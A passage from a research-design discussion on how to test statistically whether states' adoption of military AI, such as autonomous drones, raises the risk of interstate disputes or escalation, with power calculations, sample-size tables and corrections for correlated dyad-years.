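The onset model would estimate whether a new dispute became more likely after one or both states adopted a given type of AI. A directed version would distinguish the adopter's actions from its rival's. The model should include years since adoption as a separate variable, because Horowitz's argument implies that the risk may be highest soon after adoption.

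Alongside the escalation model, researchers should count severe disputes per dyad-year, because extra minor disputes alone can lower the share that escalate.

The best comparison pairs would resemble the AI-adopting pairs in borders, military strength and recent disputes before adoption. A study of autonomous drones should use comparison pairs that already have remotely piloted ones, because a comparison with states that have no drones would mix the effect of autonomy with the effect of removing the crew. Pairs that adopt AI a few years later are also useful, since they are likely to resemble the early adopters more than pairs that never adopt it do.

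### How long the test would take

Researchers usually want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect, known as 80 percent power, and accept a 5 percent chance of a false alarm when there is no effect. If p₀ is the yearly risk of a dispute without AI and p₁ is the risk with it, each group needs approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

dyad-years. The number 1.96 comes from the 5 percent false-alarm rate and 0.84 from the 80 percent power. The difference between the risks is squared, so halving the effect makes the required sample about four times as large.

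| Yearly risk without AI | Yearly risk with AI | Dyad-years needed per group | Years needed with 300 exposed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.25% | 27,900 | 93 |
| 1% | 1.5% | 7,700 | 26 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,300 | 8 |

A test could therefore detect a doubling of the risk within a decade, but would take most of a century to detect a 25% increase. More comparison pairs would shorten these waits somewhat, but even with an unlimited number, the test would take about 52 years to detect the smallest effect and 5 years to detect the largest.

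These figures assume that every dyad-year is independent, which is far too optimistic. Twenty-five states are enough to form 300 pairs, so the sample might reflect only 25 governments' decisions to adopt AI. A change of leader in one country could affect 24 pairs at once.

Years within the same pair also resemble each other. A standard correction multiplies the required sample by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of years observed per pair and ρ is the correlation between those years. Detecting a doubling would then take about 12 years instead of 8 if ρ = 0.05, and about 30 if ρ = 0.1. If ρ is above roughly 0.13, 300 pairs are too few however many years are observed, because each additional year adds too little new information. Comparing each pair with itself before and after adoption would reduce this problem, but would not remove the dependence between pairs that share a state.

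Escalation to war is even harder to study. If AI cut the share of disputes that become wars from 4 to 2 percent, detecting the change would take about 1,140 disputes in each group. At a 2 percent yearly risk of a dispute, the 300 exposed pairs would have six disputes a year, so they would need 190 years to reach that number. A more common outcome, such as whether the target responds with force, would be easier to study. If AI cut the share of targets that do so from 50 to 30 percent, 90 disputes per group would be enough, and the exposed pairs would reach that number in 15 years.

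### Rivals and individual incidents

A test could be shorter if it studied only the pairs of states most likely to fight. Kempkey and colleagues cite research on long-running rivalries in which about 5 percent of pairs accounted for a disproportionate share of conflict. If rivals have a 10 percent yearly risk of a dispute, detecting a rise to 12.5 percent takes about 2,500 dyad-years per group instead of 27,900. But there are fewer rivals, so with 60 exposed pairs the test would still take about 42 years. Its result also might not apply to pairs with calmer relationships.

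Researchers could also count individual incidents, such as border violations, warning shots and interceptions. Suppose 30 exposed rival pairs average six incidents a year, and AI raises the average to 7.5. If incidents were independent, researchers could detect the increase with about 47 dyad-years per group, or less than two years of data. But real incidents come in bursts, and if this made the variance of the yearly count five times as large, the test would need about eight years. That is still much less than the 42 years needed to detect a 25% increase in disputes.

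Incident counts differ from counts of dispute onset because, under COW's six-month rule, 20 interceptions in one summer may all belong to a single dispute. Researchers would also need to know how many patrols each side flew and whether a person or software controlled them. If a state doubled its patrols after adopting AI and incidents also doubled, each patrol would be no more likely to lead to an incident than before.
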